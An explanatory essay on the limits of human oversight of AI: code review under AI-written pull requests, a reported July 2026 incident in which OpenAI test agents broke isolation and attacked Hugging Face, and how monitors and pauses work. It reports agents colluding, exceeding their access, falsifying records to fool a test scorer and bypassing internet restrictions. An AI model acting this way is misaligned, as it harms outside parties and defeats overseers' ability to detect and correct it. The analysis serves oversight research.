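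They also doubt that people can usefully oversee a language model's changes to complex software as it makes them, since even the software's own developers often don't understand the effects. People can still review such changes afterwards. How much this helps depends on how soon they find the problem and whether they can undo the damage, which is often possible with a fraudulent payment but not with a published secret.

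A system can also lose its overseer when people start using it in a new way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose designers assume that someone inside can take over in heavy rain. That assumption fails if the owner sends the car to collect children or deliver parcels, although the car hasn't changed.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software development provides some of the best evidence on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026.

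In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
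| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages don't show how hard the reviewers worked. For every 39 pull requests that received a written comment before, about 65 did by the end, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

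He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes shortly after AI-written changes weren't unusually common. These results are encouraging, but the measures would miss a security flaw nobody had discovered, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion, so even with automated help, people remained a bottleneck.

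The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. But other research suggests that the shift isn't unique to this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and people often steered the AI instead of reviewing its code independently. In a developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI reviewers didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

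Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring oversight by multiplying the share of cases it covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of those that people then correct. If reviewers notice half of the serious flaws in the changes they review, and the company fixes 90% of those, then human review of 89% of changes removes about 40% of all serious flaws, and human review of 68% removes about 31%. The automated reviewers would have to make up the difference, and the study didn't measure whether they did.

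### The July attack on Hugging Face

Code review at least has a fixed point when someone can look at the work. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI took more than a week to realize its own agents were responsible.

The fullest independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a set of cybersecurity tests beginning on 8 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

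| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The tests begin, and the first agent posts a message that evening |
| 9 | Agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered from its records |
| 11 | The attack reaches the systems that run Hugging Face's service |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts the company |
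| 19 | OpenAI discovers that agents have also broken into its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI realizes that its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The dates for Hugging Face's records and response come from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarizes the company's report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the sequence of events from 16 to 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its announcement on 21 July.

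Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after it reached the company's main systems. OpenAI took nine days from the same point to connect the attack with its own agents, and did so only when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned they had already been cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. It also reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents identified a weakness in a machine underlying their testing environment, so the risk continued after the attack.

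At first, the message board spread much like the mistake that doubles every hour. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours of the first message, which is slightly more than one doubling an hour if "a few" means five. Growth then slowed, and the total did not reach about 1,200 until 13 July. An overseer who looked at the board on its first evening would have had a much smaller problem than one who looked three days later.

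OpenAI needed an alarm and someone to respond to it more than it needed a faster reader. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about five working weeks to read at ten seconds each. But one message would have been enough to show that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were talking to each other.

Investigating the attack took longer than the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, used AI to classify the messages, and published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after Hugging Face cut off access. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the team examined, though only on a small scale. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the program that scored their tests rather than people, but investigators rely on the same records.

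The public learned of other incidents even later. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported that month in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...". Companies may find a problem before they disclose it, so the delay in detection may have been much shorter than the delay in disclosure.

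### Monitors that call for a person

AI developers increasingly rely on automated monitors to watch their agents and alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor can check an action in seconds and run all night. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI (2026) maintains that safeguards it already used in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them where the agents were running.

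OpenAI's plans include monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and centralizing its response to incidents. The July records suggest that monitoring this reasoning can work with current models. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote openly about cheating, and that many wanted to alter the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning could therefore have detected much of the cheating. Developers can't assume that later models will be as open.

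People also have to be able to check the alarms as they come in. If 30,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour, and a monitor wrongly flags one safe action in 1,000, it will raise 3,000 false alarms an hour. At two minutes each, checking them would occupy 100 people at all times. If the monitor flags only one safe action in 100,000, one person can keep up, but a monitor set to raise so few alarms will probably miss more dangerous actions. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees working 40 hours a week.

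Delay matters here too, because an agent that keeps working while an alarm waits in a queue can do more damage. A developer can avoid this by having the monitor stop the agent until a person decides whether to restart it. False alarms then reduce the agent's working time, which brings back the pressure that Schulman described.

A pause does the same for a whole company. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", August 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", August 2026). In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, OpenAI paused further training and use of its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after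 agent bypasses internet curbs").

These pauses give people time to understand what went wrong, and they prevent the paused systems from making it worse. But each one began after an incident, so somebody or something had to notice the problem first. A pause also requires people who can decide when it is safe to continue, which may be harder than deciding to stop.

With monitors in place, people no longer have to watch every action, but they still have to decide what should raise an alarm, investigate the alarms and check some of the cases that raised none. They also have to warn anyone outside the company whom an agent may have harmed. Hugging Face could protect itself because it had its own staff and alarms, but a small business or a private individual might not notice an attack.

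Most of this work is about catching failures, which is only part of what Shah wanted from continual feedback. Developers gather most human preference data before they release a model, so they need another way to learn when people's preferences change after release. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent has a rule that patients wait for a bed in their own ward, and the staff later decide that urgent cases should take any free bed. The agent can keep following the old rule without setting off an alarm, because the monitor checks it against that rule too, so someone has to update both.
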